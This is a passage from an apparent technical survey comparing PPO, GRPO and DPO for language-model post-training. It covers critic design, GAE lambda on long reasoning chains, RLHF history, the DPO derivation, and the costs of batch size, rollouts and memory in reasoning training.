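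Much of the 2026 work on critics therefore tries to make a trained network more accurate instead. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), for example, has the critic write out its reasoning before it gives a value.

### Ordinary PPO without the collapse

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), from StepFun and Tsinghua University, published *Open-Reasoner-Zero* in the same month as VC-PPO. They trained long-reasoning models with PPO and needed neither critic pretraining nor separate lambdas. They used $\lambda = 1$, no KL penalty and a reward of 1 for a correct final answer. Models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters all improved steadily.

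The 32-billion-parameter model scored 48.1 per cent on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0 for the model DeepSeek trained with GRPO from the same base. Scores on two other tests were also close, at 92.2 against 91.6 per cent and 55.5 against 55.0. Hu and colleagues needed only a tenth as many training steps, but steps can differ in size, so they did not necessarily use a tenth of the compute.

They also compared $\lambda = 1$ with 0.95. At 1, the training reward rose quickly and settled at about 0.8. At 0.95, it rose slowly and fluctuated more, and the length of the answers became unstable. Jia, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) argue the opposite in *CVPO*, that setting $\lambda$ to 1 makes training fluctuate more because it gives up GAE's noise reduction.

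VC-PPO did worst at $\lambda = 1$, so the two papers seem to contradict each other. Batch size may explain much of the difference. Wei and colleagues point out that larger batches reduce noise but not bias, so a high $\lambda$ works better with them. Hu and colleagues averaged each policy update over 8,192 answers, 64 for each of 128 prompts. The VC-PPO paper does not give its batch size, but the same group's baseline in *VAPO* used 512 answers per update. If VC-PPO also used 512, its updates would have been about four times as noisy as Hu and colleagues'. VC-PPO's critic was also pretrained, which reduces the bias at lower values of $\lambda$.

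Several other choices also helped the critic. It started from the base model with a random output layer, so it did not inherit a reward model's low scores for unfinished text. Its learning rate was five times the policy's, and it received 12 updates for each policy update, both of which helped it keep up with the changing policy.

Clipping never took effect in this "ordinary PPO", because the policy was updated only once on each batch, when all probability ratios were still 1. With no KL penalty or bootstrapping either, the method reduced to the basic policy gradient with the critic's prediction as a baseline. The result therefore shows that a critic can be useful on long answers, but not that clipping works there.

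It also helps explain why the scores were so close to GRPO's. At $\lambda = 1$, each token's advantage is the final reward minus the critic's baseline. If that baseline mostly reflects how hard the problem is, it will be similar to GRPO's group average, and tokens in the same answer will get similar advantages.

Hu and colleagues also tested the KL penalty by training a 7-billion-parameter model with the penalty in the reward, with the penalty in the loss, and without it. The model trained without it had the best average score and wrote the longest answers.

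### Is PPO at fault, or its inherited settings?

Yuan and colleagues trace the default $\lambda$ of 0.95 to simulated robots and Atari games, where the sum of rewards over many steps is very noisy. Schulman and colleagues usually got their best results with $\lambda$ between 0.9 and 0.99 on tasks such as teaching a simulated robot to run. The robot got a reward for its forward speed every hundredth of a second. With $\lambda = 0.96$ and a typical discount of 0.995 on later rewards, the weights faded over about 22 steps, or a fifth of a second. A push from a joint changes a robot's speed almost at once, so this short window captured much of its effect. By contrast, a wrong step in a proof may not affect the reward until the final answer, thousands of tokens later.

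The other two faulty settings, training the critic on GAE targets and starting it from a reward model, do not come from robotics. Schulman and colleagues trained their critic on full returns, as VC-PPO does. They also tried GAE targets and noticed no difference, which is plausible when every step has its own reward. Starting the critic from a reward model comes from preference training. InstructGPT did so, and its answers were short enough that the mismatch did less harm.

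PPO doesn't require any of these settings, so the collapse that Yuan and colleagues studied is weak evidence against PPO itself. Changing the critic's initialization and training targets was enough to prevent it.

Other weaknesses remain after the settings are corrected. Qi and colleagues saw training collapse at $\lambda = 1$ and solved the problem by replacing PPO's clipping rule. They made four updates per batch, so clipping was active, unlike in the runs by Hu and colleagues. With the new rule, lowering $\lambda$ to 0.99 for both the policy and an ordinary critic made training unstable again. The critic in *VinePPO* also ranked steps poorly, even though it had learned from full outcomes. No choice of $\lambda$ can solve that problem, which comes from learning values from one reward per answer. Setting $\lambda$ to 1 only keeps the critic's errors from biasing the policy, and it adds noise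 that can grow with the length of the answer.

The early comparisons also left out much of the useful range of $\lambda$. *Le Critique* (2026) points out that several of them compared $\lambda = 1$ only with values far too low for their answer lengths, and that DeepSeek-R1's researchers reported only 0.95 and 1. To keep 40 per cent of the final reward at the first token of an 8,192-token answer, $\lambda$ must be about 0.99989. A search that tries only 0.95, 0.99 and 1 misses every value at which a long answer gets both a substantial direct reward signal and some help from the critic.

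## Why PPO became the default for preference training

The PPO settings that fail on long chains of thought had worked for years in preference training. Answers there are short, the reward is unreliable, and the policy needs to move only a little from its starting point. These conditions suit PPO, which limits the size of each policy update and uses a critic. PPO also became the default because OpenAI had published a working recipe that other groups copied.

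### Short answers, small steps and fresh samples

In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024), Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues reproduced OpenAI's summarisation work with open models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Their setup had both faults that Yuan and colleagues blame for PPO's collapse on long reasoning. The critic began as a copy of the reward model, which gave unfinished summaries almost entirely negative scores, and $\lambda$ was 0.95. PPO still beat supervised training at every summary length. With GPT-3.5 as the judge, the best 6.9-billion-parameter model's summaries beat human-written ones nearly 80 per cent of the time.

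The summaries had at most 53 tokens, so the final score's effect on the early tokens weakened far less than it does in a long chain of thought. The two studies also differed in model, task and reward, so comparing them provides some evidence, but not proof, that length caused the difference.

Small steps suit a learned reward, because a reward model is most reliable on answers like those it was trained on. They were also enough to improve the policy. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes early experiments at Anthropic with models of up to 52 billion parameters. The reward rose roughly in line with the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, and the curves for different model sizes were roughly parallel. This suggests that most of the training stayed close to the initial policy, where limiting how far the policy can move does little harm.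 But a low learning rate also keeps steps small, so this argument supports caution in general and only weakly supports clipping.

Two of Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter runs moved much further, with KL divergences of about 50 and 85 nats. At their $\beta$ of 0.05, the KL penalty subtracted 2.5 and 4.3 points from the reward. The reward model's scores rose by more than that, so the runs succeeded by the training objective. But GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20 per cent of the time, and some of the text ran whole sentences together without spaces. The likely cause is a poor reward model, which PPO's two restraints could not make up for. At this size, the reward model agreed with GPT-3.5's preferences only about 40 per cent of the time, compared with 73 and 77 per cent for the two larger ones.

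The third technical reason is that PPO trains on answers from the current policy, so the reward model scores any new habits the policy picks up. People can also label the new answers and correct the reward model. Anthropic retrained its reward models and policies about once a week on new human feedback, which substantially raised the models' ratings in crowdworker comparisons. But any method that samples from the current policy has this advantage, including REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient method, which is much simpler than PPO.

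### Habit and shared code

None of these reasons applies only to PPO, so habit must explain part of its success. PPO already had a reputation from games, including OpenAI's system for Dota 2, and many early projects then followed ChatGPT's example. According to Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, several research projects later showed that REINFORCE-style methods, which save the memory needed for a critic, were also promising. Because these results came after PPO was widely adopted, the field did not choose PPO by comparing the options.

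Existing software reinforced the use of PPO, since a group that wanted to do RLHF in 2023 could start from working PPO code. Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) based their PPO code for *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* on the DeepSpeed-Chat library. Even Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), who proposed replacing PPO in *Direct Preference Optimization*, could take their PPO baseline from an existing library, trlX.

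### The price in details and tuning

Working code did not make OpenAI's results easy to repeat. Interconnects' *How RLHF works, part 2* noted that 17 months after ChatGPT's release, there was still no fully open replication of its fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues chose the older summarisation work because short summaries are cheap to generate and easier to judge. They documented 25 details of the implementation, several of which can spoil a run:

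- Dropout, a common training technique, switches off random parts of the network on each pass. It has to be off for PPO. With dropout on, the same model gives the same token a different probability each time, so the probability ratios are not 1 at the first update and the KL estimate is unreliable.
- Many programs use the same token to end a text and to fill unused space in a batch. Supervised training ignores the filler, so the model never learns to stop. Huang and colleagues gave each purpose its own token.
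- The reward model's score means something only at the end token, because its training used only that position. In one example the score was negative for most of the summary and reached 0.65 at the end. A summary that runs into the length limit has no end token, so it gets a fixed score of −1, which also teaches the model to be brief.
- Dividing the rewards by their standard deviation, an optional step called reward whitening, made the summaries shorter and lowered their win rate. At equal length they were about as good as before.

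One choice about scaling changed the length of the summaries, and GPT-3.5 tended to choose longer ones, which makes algorithms harder to compare. Other details hardly matter. For example, padding the text on the left instead of the right changed the largest reward model's average score by about 0.0005.

Xu and colleagues measured how much PPO gains from tuning. They started with a batch size of 64 and added three changes in turn. For dialogue, they used the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 and scored its answers with a separate reward model. For programming, they used the 34-billion-parameter Code Llama and counted a problem as solved if any of five attempts passed the tests.

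| Training | Dialogue, reward | Introductory programming, per cent solved |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 0.532 | 38.6 |
| PPO, batch size 64 | 0.706 | 18.0 |
| + normalised advantages | 0.716 | 38.1 |
| + larger batch | 0.716 | 42.3 |
| + slowly updated reference model | 0.718 | 44.4 |

In dialogue, untuned PPO delivered 94 per cent of the total gain. In programming, it halved the model's score, and PPO beat supervised training only with a larger batch size. The two tasks also used different models and types of reward, but the results fit the view that preference training is unusually tolerant of rough PPO settings. That tolerance would have helped PPO spread.

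### Deriving DPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, starts from the best policy $\pi^*$ under the KL penalty and solves its formula for the reward:

$$R(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

This is no use on its own, because computing $Z(x)$ would require a sum over every possible answer. But preference data only ever compare two answers to the same prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, which InstructGPT's reward model also used, assumes that people prefer answer $y_w$ to answer $y_l$ with probability

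$$p(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(R(x,y_w) - R(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Both rewards contain the same $\beta \log Z(x)$, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other. What remains depends only on the policy and the reference model. DPO puts the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^*$, which gives each answer an implicit reward of $\hat{r} = \beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. Training then maximises the probability of the choices people made. If $\hat{r}_w$ and $\hat{r}_l$ are the implicit rewards of the preferred and the rejected answer, the loss is

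$$L_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma(\hat{r}_w - \hat{r}_l)\right]$$

The policy thus doubles as a reward model, and training fits its implicit rewards to the comparisons just as one would fit an ordinary reward model. The gradient is

$$\nabla L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sigma(\hat{r}_l - \hat{r}_w)\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)\big)\right]$$

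Each DPO update pushes the probability of the preferred answer up and that of the rejected answer down, scaled by a weight. The weight is 0.5 at the start, when the policy equals the reference model. It falls to 0.12 when the preferred answer's implicit reward is two points higher than the rejected answer's, and rises to 0.88 when it is two points lower. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weight the model's text can degenerate.

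Suppose $\beta = 0.1$ and training has doubled the probability of the preferred answer and halved that of the rejected one. The implicit rewards are then +0.07 and −0.07, which predicts that people choose the preferred answer only 53 per cent of the time. To predict 90 per cent, the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected one's must grow by a factor of $9^{10}$, or about 3.5 billion. This requires only a small change per token, because an answer's probability is a product over its tokens. With two 30-token summaries, it is enough to raise the probability of each token in the preferred summary, and lower that of each token in the rejected one, by a factor of about 1.4.

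### What DPO saves and what it gives up

DPO needs only the policy and the frozen reference model in memory, while PPO also needs a reward model and a critic. PPO also has to generate text throughout training. DPO trains on answers from a stored dataset, so its training loop looks like ordinary supervised learning.

DPO's reliance on stored answers is also a weakness. Its loss depends only on the difference between two answers' implicit rewards, so the policy can reduce the loss while making both answers less likely. Huang and colleagues found that the implicit rewards of preferred and rejected answers both generally fell during training. When both answers become less likely, the probability shifts to other answers, which nobody may have compared.

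In a minimal example from Xu and colleagues, the reference model gives each of two answers half the time and never gives a third. The dataset's only comparison favours the first answer over the second. DPO's loss is at its minimum whenever the policy never gives the second answer, so a policy that gives the third answer 90 per cent of the time can still minimise it. PPO cannot learn this policy, because the KL penalty is infinite for an answer that the reference model never gives.

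The example is weaker evidence than it appears, because real language models almost never assign a probability of exactly zero. If the third answer were just rare, a reward model trained on the same single comparison might overrate it too, and PPO could then learn to produce it. In practice, PPO differs from DPO because it samples from the policy it is training. If that policy drifts towards such answers, PPO will sample them, and the KL penalty will discourage them. DPO has no such check unless the answers happen to be in the dataset.

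DPO's implicit reward also predicts human choices less accurately than an explicit reward model does. When Huang and colleagues trained both on the same comparisons in the same order, the implicit reward was less accurate on held-out human choices at all three model sizes and with all four random seeds.

### PPO against DPO, 2023 and 2024

The first comparison favoured DPO. Rafailov and colleagues used each method to train a 6-billion-parameter model to summarise Reddit posts. GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones 61 per cent of the time and PPO's 57 per cent of the time, with each method at its best sampling temperature. On news articles, which neither model was trained on, DPO won 36 per cent of the time and PPO 26 per cent. In a small human study, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 per cent of the time.

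The dialogue experiment provides much less evidence about PPO because Rafailov and colleagues did not train a PPO model for it. They tested a public one, could not get it to beat a base model, and used the best of 128 sampled answers as a rough stand-in for PPO.

Xu and colleagues found the opposite after tuning PPO as described above. They tested two versions of DPO on Anthropic's dialogue dataset. One used the stored answers. In the other, iterative DPO, the model generated new answers and a reward model labelled them. The separate reward model scored DPO at 0.611, iterative DPO at 0.678 and PPO at 0.718, so generating new answers closed about three fifths of the gap in reward. In direct comparisons judged by GPT-4, PPO beat DPO by 42 per cent to 30 and iterative DPO by 36 to 28, and the rest were ties.

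The safety experiments in "Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?" show how much DPO depends on a good match between the dataset and the policy. Starting from a model trained on general instructions, PPO produced safe answers 99.5 per cent of the time and DPO only 55.4 per cent. Supervised training on safe answers from the dataset raised DPO's rate to 71.8 per cent. Removing pairs in which both answers were safe or both unsafe raised it to 95.8 per cent, and four rounds of iterative DPO raised it to 99.9 per cent, but the answers from iterative DPO remained much less helpful than PPO's.

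The gaps between PPO and DPO were largest in programming, where tests supplied the reward. On competition problems, the 34-billion-parameter model solved 22.4 per cent after PPO and 15.2 per cent after supervised training alone. It solved 3.2 per cent after iterative DPO and none after ordinary DPO, which left much of its output meaningless. PPO did not reliably improve on supervised training. With a 7-billion-parameter model, it did slightly worse at all three levels of an easier benchmark. These results are strong evidence against DPO for code, but weak evidence about the smaller differences between the two methods in preference training.

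A third set of experiments came from Tülu, a series of openly documented models. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) summarises them as showing that PPO could slightly outperform DPO on several benchmarks, and that larger reward models and synthetic preference data also improved results. By the end of 2024, a well-tuned PPO seemed somewhat better than DPO on stored data, but it needed far more computing resources.

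### The benchmark of seventeen algorithms

Spangher and colleagues, most of them at Google Research, ran a far broader test with more than 3,500 training runs. They describe it as a benchmark of seventeen algorithms, though the results list eighteen. They used each algorithm to train a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. A 7-billion-parameter judge model then compared the best model from each algorithm with the supervised model it had started from.

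| Method | Summaries, win rate in per cent | Helpfulness and harmlessness, win rate in per cent |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 75 | 68 |
| DPO, online | 69 | 69 |
| REINFORCE with a baseline | 69 | 69 |
| Imitating the best of several samples | 68 | 58 |
| REINFORCE | 64 | 67 |
| PPO | 58 | 59 |
| Actor-critic | 56 | 59 |
| Deep Q-network | 35 | 42 |

PPO came tenth on summaries and tied for sixth on helpfulness and harmlessness. Its ranks were the same with a smaller judge. Each win rate is based on 200 prompts, so its standard error is about 3.5 points. The judge was also right only about 70 per cent of the time. PPO's lead over actor-critic on summaries could easily be due to chance. Its deficit of 10 or 11 points against DPO is less likely to be, since it appeared on both tasks.

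Every method got the same tuning budget of three values for each of three settings. For PPO these were the learning rate, the weight of the KL penalty and the sampling temperature. The search left out $\lambda$ and batch size, although Xu and colleagues' PPO had needed a larger batch to beat supervised training on introductory programming problems. The equal budget probably put PPO at a disadvantage, because it has more settings to tune than most of the other methods. The comparison is therefore a fair test of what a team can expect from PPO with little effort, but not of the best PPO can do.

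The DPO in this benchmark collected new preferences during training, so it had the fresh samples that ordinary DPO lacks. Together with Xu and colleagues' iterative version, this suggests that much of PPO's earlier advantage came from fresh samples, which other methods can use without a critic or clipping.

Spangher and colleagues also argue that PPO ranked in the middle because clipping each update while penalising distance from the starting model restricts the policy too much. Their experiments do not test this explanation, because they include no version of PPO without clipping. GRPO's win on summaries is also evidence against it, since GRPO normally uses the same clipping and also has a KL penalty.

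The models were small, and some policies earned high rewards with broken text, in one case a word fragment repeated dozens of times. The methods might rank differently with larger models and better reward models.

### Does PPO remain the default?

It is fair to call PPO the default for 2022 and most of 2023. Xu and colleagues say that both ChatGPT and Claude were trained with PPO. By the end of that period, developers of open models were already moving away from it. Huang and colleagues list Zephyr, a 70-billion-parameter Tülu model and Mixtral among the models trained with DPO. In 2025, Spangher and colleagues wrote that PPO had "fallen out of favor".

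In his December 2026 lecture, Lambert describes preference training as many rounds in which the model writes new answers and a reward model or another language model scores them. He gives three options for the optimiser in each round, without ranking them: DPO, PPO, and rejection sampling, which trains the model to imitate only the best-scoring answers.

Recent preference stages can keep the structure of early RLHF without requiring PPO. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, ends with an RLHF stage for open-ended questions, whose answers no program can check. The policy writes fresh answers to prompts from Anthropic's dialogue dataset, and an open 8-billion-parameter reward model scores them, with a penalty for excessive length. The stage does not use the dataset's human preference labels. With prompts from a more varied dataset, the reward rose slowly and scientific reasoning and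 instruction following declined, because the reward model could not score the answers reliably. This design could use PPO, GRPO or REINFORCE, but all would face the same problem with the reward model.

Multi-teacher on-policy distillation, a newer practice, makes the question harder to answer. Laboratories first train a specialist teacher for each domain, often with older methods. The final model then writes its own answers and learns to match the teachers' token probabilities on them. PPO could therefore have been used to train a teacher but not the final model. According to Lambert, several 2026 models, including DeepSeek V4 and recent GPT models, were trained this way.

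The public evidence contradicts the claim that PPO remains the default for preference training among open models, but it is too limited to support or refute the claim for closed ones. Leading laboratories seldom publish which optimiser they use for preference training, and even less often publish its settings or the alternatives they rejected. A company's past use of PPO, as with ChatGPT, does not show whether its current models are trained with it.

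## Why reasoning training converges slowly

Slow convergence can mean that training needs many policy updates, many rollouts or many hours. These measures often give different results, so a method can be fast by one and slow by another.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, report all three for the same task. They used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics until it reached about 77 per cent on two years of AIME problems. They kept the hardware the same and changed only the batch size and learning rate.

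| Batch size, in rollouts | Policy updates | Rollouts used | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 200 | 102,400 | 13.6 |
| 1,024 | 120 | 122,880 | 11.9 |
| 2,048 | 60 | 122,880 | 9.5 |
| 4,096 | 30 | 122,880 | 8.8 |
| 8,192 | 15 | 122,880 | 8.4 |
| 16,384 | 12 | 196,608 | 14.7 |
| 32,768 | 6 | 196,608 | 14.0 |

The largest batches needed the fewest updates, the smallest needed the fewest rollouts, and batches of 8,192 took the least time. Li and colleagues tested the model only at intervals, so the small lead of the 512-rollout run may not be real. But the run with six updates took more than five hours longer than the run with 15, so a learning curve plotted against updates is a poor guide to training time.

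### One reward for thousands of tokens

Reasoning training needs many rollouts partly because each one provides little information. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit for the whole answer. Most tokens have little effect on the outcome, so the updates to their probabilities are noise.

Wei and colleagues derive a limit on how fast this noise can grow with length. Write $x_t = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)$ for the push from token $t$, so that the gradient estimate from one answer with reward $R$ is $\hat{g} = R\sum_t x_t$. Given the text so far, each push averages to zero over the tokens the policy could choose. The pushes at different positions are therefore uncorrelated, and their squared sizes simply add up:

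$$\mathbb{E}\Big\|\sum_{t=1}^{T} x_t\Big\|^2 = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}\|x_t\|^2 \le CT$$

Here $C$ is an upper limit on the average squared push at any position. If the reward lies between 0 and 1, multiplying by it cannot make the sum larger, so the variance of $\hat{g}$ is at most $CT$. Dividing the variance by the squared length of the true gradient $g$ gives the noise scale:

$$\nu = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{g})}{\|g\|^2} \le \frac{CT}{\|g\|^2} - 1$$

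The bound is 500 times as high for a 24,000-token answer as for a 48-token summary, if $C$ and the true gradient stay the same.

The noise scale $\nu$ indicates how many rollouts an update needs. For an unbiased gradient estimate averaged over $B$ rollouts, the cosine of the angle between the estimate and the true gradient is roughly $1/\sqrt{1+\nu/B}$, where 1 means the same direction. With a noise scale of 144, a batch of 144 rollouts gives a cosine of 0.71. If the noise scale rises to 4,032, the same batch gives 0.19, and reaching 0.71 again takes 4,032 rollouts.

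Wei and colleagues measured those two noise scales for GRPO on a simulated running robot, with episodes of 5 and 200 actions. The noise scale grew 28-fold as episodes became 40 times longer. On a simpler task, balancing a pendulum, it grew 41-fold, from 13 to 533, for the same increase in length.

Linear growth in noise assumes that the reward stays between 0 and 1 at any length, that $C$ does not grow with length, and that the true gradient does not shrink. If the gradient does shrink, the noise scale can grow faster than length. The proof also covers only the basic policy gradient with at most a fixed baseline for each prompt, so it excludes GRPO's group average, PPO's bootstrapped advantages and averaging over answers of different lengths.

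For language models, gradient noise probably depends more on the number of uncertain choices than on the number of tokens. When the policy is almost sure of the next token, choosing it adds almost nothing to the gradient. The gradient estimate from a long but mostly predictable answer could therefore be much less noisy than the bound allows.

Li and colleagues' runs provide indirect evidence that noise dominates gradient estimates in reasoning training. If an estimate were pure noise, its length would shrink with the square root of the batch size, an exponent of −0.5. Between 512 and 8,192 rollouts, the measured exponent was −0.47, so even gradients averaged over thousands of rollouts were mostly noise.

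A critic can reduce this noise, but more rollouts cannot correct the bias that an inaccurate critic adds when $\lambda$ is too low.

### Waiting for the longest answer

Rollouts are also slow to produce. A language model writes one token at a time, and for each token the GPU must read all the model's weights from memory. The GPU can use a single reading to extend many answers, so writing several at once takes only slightly longer than writing one. Li and colleagues calculate that for a 110-billion-parameter model, working on 32 times as many answers would make each step only 2.3 times as long. Training does not have this problem, because it processes all the tokens in an answer in parallel.

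On-policy training slows down most when answers differ in length. Suppose a batch has 512 answers, of which 511 end within 4,000 tokens and one runs to 24,000. For the last 20,000 tokens, the hardware repeatedly reads the full set of weights to extend a single answer. The update cannot begin until that answer ends, so the longest answer determines how long the whole step takes.

Training agents also takes longer because the model has to wait for its tools. In Wei and colleagues' terminal tasks, rollouts averaged 26 to 30 turns, and commands took about 2.6 seconds per turn to run in the sandbox. This waiting adds more than a minute to each rollout.

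Generation took most of the compute in two agent set-ups from 2026. Wei and colleagues estimate that it took about 80 per cent of the GPU-hours in their GRPO runs. In *PEARL*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to fix software bugs and found that rollouts took 81.8 per cent of the running time. This second figure is a share of time, not GPU-hours. Rollouts had four times as many GPUs as training, so their share of the GPU-hours of actual work was about 95 per cent.

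When Zhu and colleagues increased rollout GPUs from 16 to 24, rollout time fell by only 10.3 per cent. Each GPU had fewer answers to work on but still had to read the same weights. They estimate that even with unlimited GPUs, rollouts would take 216 seconds per step and training 164, because an agent must finish one turn before it can start the next.

### Asynchronous training

Asynchronous training avoids most of this waiting by running generation and training at the same time on separate machines. *RLAX* (2025) describes Apple's system, in which a trainer regularly sends new weights to a central server. Many rollout workers fetch the latest weights from it and continue generating.

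Samples become stale when the trainer updates the policy during a rollout. If an agent needs 20 minutes for a task and the trainer updates the policy every four minutes, the policy that began the rollout is five versions old by the end. Most systems therefore limit the age of the data, and Wei and colleagues allowed at most four versions.

Some systems go further and replace the model's weights while it is still generating an answer. The old policy then generates the first part of the answer, and newer ones generate the rest. The research firm SemiAnalysis describes this technique, which comes from a system called PipelineRL. Training tolerates somewhat old samples, but learning suffers when they become too old. Truncated importance weights, score centering and other corrections raise the tolerable age but don't remove the limit.

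*APRIL* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a related approach, partial rollouts, to handle the few answers that run much longer than the rest. The system interrupts unfinished answers and continues them in a later step instead of restarting them.

GRPO adds a further delay because it cannot compute an advantage for any answer until all the answers to that prompt are complete. SAO, a critic-based method from 2026, uses only one rollout per prompt.

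Asynchronous training still does not balance the two stages. When generation is slower, the training GPUs sit idle after each update until the next batch arrives. Zhu and colleagues' system lends these idle GPUs to the rollout workers and reorganises how the workers share the load. It processed up to 36 per cent more data than an earlier system when both had the same changing supply of GPUs.

### Truncated PPO

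*Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (Fan, Yue and colleagues, 2025) updates the policy before its answers are finished. An answer can have up to 24,000 tokens, but each training step adds at most 8,000 to it. Finished answers then leave the batch, new prompts take their places, and the remaining answers continue in the next step. The method comes from ByteDance, as do VC-PPO and *VAPO*.

An unfinished answer has no reward yet, so the method relies on the critic:

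1. The policy writes up to 8,000 new tokens for each answer.
2. GAE computes advantages from the critic's predictions, on the assumption that the last token before the cut left the chance of success unchanged.
3. The policy trains on all the new tokens, except that the method can leave out the last few before the cut, whose advantages are least reliable.
4. The critic trains only on finished answers, using their actual rewards.

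Truncating a response does little harm because $\lambda$ is 0.95, so an advantage hardly depends on anything thousands of tokens later. Reward decay is damaging when the critic is poor, but here it allows updates before the response is finished. GRPO could not update this early because it has no critic, so it cannot compute an advantage until a verifier has checked the answer.

Fan and colleagues trained the Qwen2.5-32B base model to 62 per cent on AIME 2024, about level with *VAPO*'s 60. They matched ordinary PPO's results 2.5 times as fast. Cutting the longest generation phase from 24,000 to 8,000 tokens should make each step about three times as fast, so the measured speed-up is plausible.

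The comparison with PPO-EWMA, an asynchronous variant of PPO, is more relevant to current systems. Each step took about as long with both methods, but truncated PPO converged in 6,720 steps and PPO-EWMA in 11,200. Truncated PPO therefore converged sooner mainly because it needed fewer steps, whereas its advantage over ordinary PPO came largely from faster steps. PPO-EWMA also ended at only 52 per cent. All these results come from one base model and one mathematics test. Truncated PPO would probably work much less well with an inaccurate critic.

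### When larger batches help

Larger batches reduce noise and also use the hardware better during generation. Li and colleagues combine the two effects in a simple formula for the training time $T$, where $N$ is the number of rollouts needed to reach the target and $q$ is the number processed per hour:

$$T = \frac{N}{q}$$

A larger batch saves time only if $q$ grows by a larger factor than $N$. In the GRPO runs, going from 1,024 to 8,192 rollouts per update left $N$ unchanged and raised $q$ by 41 per cent, which cut training time by 29 per cent. At 16,384 rollouts, $q$ was 30 per cent higher than at 1,024, but $N$ was 60 per cent higher, so training took longer.

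As long as noise dominates the gradient estimate, the total number of rollouts needed, $N$, stays constant as the number per update grows. Averaging twice as many rollouts makes each update reliable enough to take a larger step, so training needs half as many updates. Once the noise is small, averaging more rollouts hardly improves the update's direction, and the extra rollouts are wasted.

The learning rate has to change with the batch size. Li and colleagues raised it in proportion to the square root of the batch size. When they doubled the batch from 1,024 to 2,048 rollouts but kept the old learning rate, training needed 67 per cent more rollouts and took 16.9 hours instead of 11.9, so testing only this change would have made larger batches appear to slow training.

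Li and colleagues ran their PPO experiments on an internal Tencent model, using questions from mathematics, science and logic. The policy learned about equally well per rollout with batches of 256 to 2,048 rollouts, but the run with 4,096 deviated from this pattern. Collecting 1,024 rollouts took 68 seconds and collecting 256 took 39, so generation was 2.29 times as fast with the larger batch. This suggests that PPO also trains faster with larger batches, but they did not report how long PPO took to reach a target.

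The critic may benefit less from larger batches than the policy does. As the batch grew, the policy's gradients shrank, as expected when noise averages out, but the critic's gradients hardly changed. The best batch size for PPO may therefore be a compromise between what suits the policy and what suits the critic. Li and colleagues made only one update per batch with either method, so their results may not apply when training reuses samples for several updates.

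### The cost of a second trained network

PPO's critic is usually as large as the policy, and a network in training needs far more memory than a frozen one. With the Adam optimiser and the usual mix of number formats, each trained parameter takes about 16 bytes. Its value and its gradient take 2 bytes each, and the optimiser keeps a more precise copy and two running averages at 4 bytes each. A frozen parameter takes only 2 bytes. For networks with 7 billion parameters, this gives:

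| Network | Memory, in gigabytes | Needed by |
|---|---|---|
| Policy, trained | 112 | PPO and GRPO |
| Critic, trained | 112 | PPO only |
| Reference model, frozen | 14 | Either, with a KL penalty |
| Reward model, frozen | 14 | Either, with a learned reward |

For preference training, PPO with all four networks needs 252 gigabytes of memory, and GRPO needs 140. For reasoning training with a verifier and no KL penalty, PPO needs 224 gigabytes and GRPO needs 112, so the critic doubles the requirement. With 80-gigabyte GPUs, this reasoning setup takes at least three GPUs for PPO and two for GRPO, before counting the memory for the text being processed. SemiAnalysis attributes GRPO's popularity among open-source developers to its lower memory requirements.

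Extra memory use slows PPO training only indirectly, because it leaves less room for processing answers in parallel or requires more GPUs. It does not make PPO learn more slowly per rollout. Developers can also reduce memory use. Wei and colleagues froze some of the critic's attention layers during reinforcement learning, which saves about 14 bytes per frozen parameter.

The critic's computing time matters less when generation takes up most of the GPU-hours. If generation takes 80 per cent of GRPO's GPU-hours and training the policy takes most of the rest, training a critic of the same size on the same text increases the total by roughly a fifth.

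Warming up the critic can take more compute than that in a short run. Wei and colleagues pretrained theirs on 3,200 rollouts for mathematics, which took about half a GPU-hour, and on 16,000 for terminal agents, which took about 50 GPU-hours. They left this out of the compute for each run because all their PPO runs on a task shared the same pretrained critic. One of their smallest terminal runs with PPO used 25,600 rollouts and an estimated 91 GPU-hours, so a team that trained only once would use 55 per cent more GPU-hours with pretraining included.

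Li and colleagues likewise trained only the critic for the first 30 steps and began counting rollouts afterwards. At a batch size of 512, their curves leave out 15,360 rollouts. Published learning curves can therefore understate how many rollouts PPO needs when a team starts without a critic.

### GRPO can be slow too

Removing the critic does not solve the problem of noisy rewards or slow generation. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Slow-Fast Policy Optimization*, found that GRPO itself had room for large savings. GRPO usually makes one update per batch and then discards the answers. Their method, SFPO, gets more out of each batch:

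1. Starting from parameters $\theta_0$, it makes $K$ ordinary updates on the same batch and arrives at $\theta_K$.
2. It moves part of the way back, to $\tilde\theta = \theta_0 + \alpha(\theta_K - \theta_0)$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1.
3. It makes one more update from $\tilde\theta$, again on the same batch.

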